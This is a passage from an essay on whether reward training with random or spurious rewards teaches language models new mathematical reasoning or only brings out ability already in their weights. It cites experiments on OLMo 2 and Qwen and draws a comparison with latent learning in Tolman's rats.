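The evidence does not single out any of these explanations. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 edition of the AIME competition, and that Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. These results fit memorization. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The model almost never reasoned in code on those puzzles, so a habit of writing code cannot be the whole explanation either.

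Changing a model's prompt can have nearly the same effect as training it with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post from the team behind the original experiment, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% compared with its default prompt. The prompt changed none of the model's parameters, so the model must already have had the ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu sensibly conclude that if researchers claim that reward improves reasoning, the reward-trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

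#### The same answers and the same random rewards

Mao and colleagues used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test answers could not explain all of their results. They compared two copies of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one trained on 5 billion more tokens from a mix with a higher share of high-quality and task-focused text. Each copy generated a set of answers, and the researchers assigned them random rewards. They then trained both copies on each set, 16 times.

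| Copy that wrote the answers | Copy that trained on them | Score before | Average score after | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 3.1% | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 27.2% | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more on average from identical answers and identical rewards. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both, so it cannot explain the difference. Something the later copy acquired from its extra text must have made it more responsive.

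In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither version included a maths problem, so the model could not have learned from solving one. The instruction apparently led it to produce some kind of mathematical reasoning, and training then made this behaviour more reliable.

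The averages are a fairer measure than the highest scores, because researchers have to check the answers to pick the best of 16 runs, and this brings back the information that the random rewards left out. But the averages are unstable. Across twelve copies from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have found a more dependable way of producing answers.

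Random rewards can raise a model's score a long way, even though they carry no information about which answers are right. This weakens the case that Xiong and colleagues' models particularly resemble Tolman's rats. The models' unrewarded phase is one of many methods that push a model towards its own output, and these can help, harm or do nothing, depending on the model and the task.

### Knowledge and performance in the same weights

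Spence and Lippitt could make a rat thirsty without changing what it knew about the maze, and Hull's equation treats habit strength and incentive as separate quantities. A language model has no such separation. Pretraining and reward training both change its weights, and the same weights can affect which facts it recalls, which method it tries and where it writes the answer. Taken literally, the claim that reward affects only performance is therefore false of language models, because reward changes what they store from the first update onwards.

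It is still worth testing the narrower claim that reward makes existing solutions more probable and adds no new ones. Pass@k can test this for problems with checkable answers, up to the number of attempts researchers can run. If a base model solves a problem with sound reasoning once in 200 attempts, reward did not have to supply the solution. If it fails 1,000 times, the solution may be missing, or it may be one step beyond what the model can already do.

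Prompts give the clearest evidence of elicitation because they leave the weights unchanged, although a prompt with worked examples can also teach the model something. Random rewards change the weights but carry no information about which answers are right. Experimenters can also limit how much information reward can add to the model, as in the experiment where training could adjust only 13 parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters hold 208 bits, equivalent to 26 characters of plain text, so nearly all the mathematics must have been in the model already. Developers usually let reward change every weight, which removes this limit, and a higher score alone is then not enough to tell how much the model learned from the reward.
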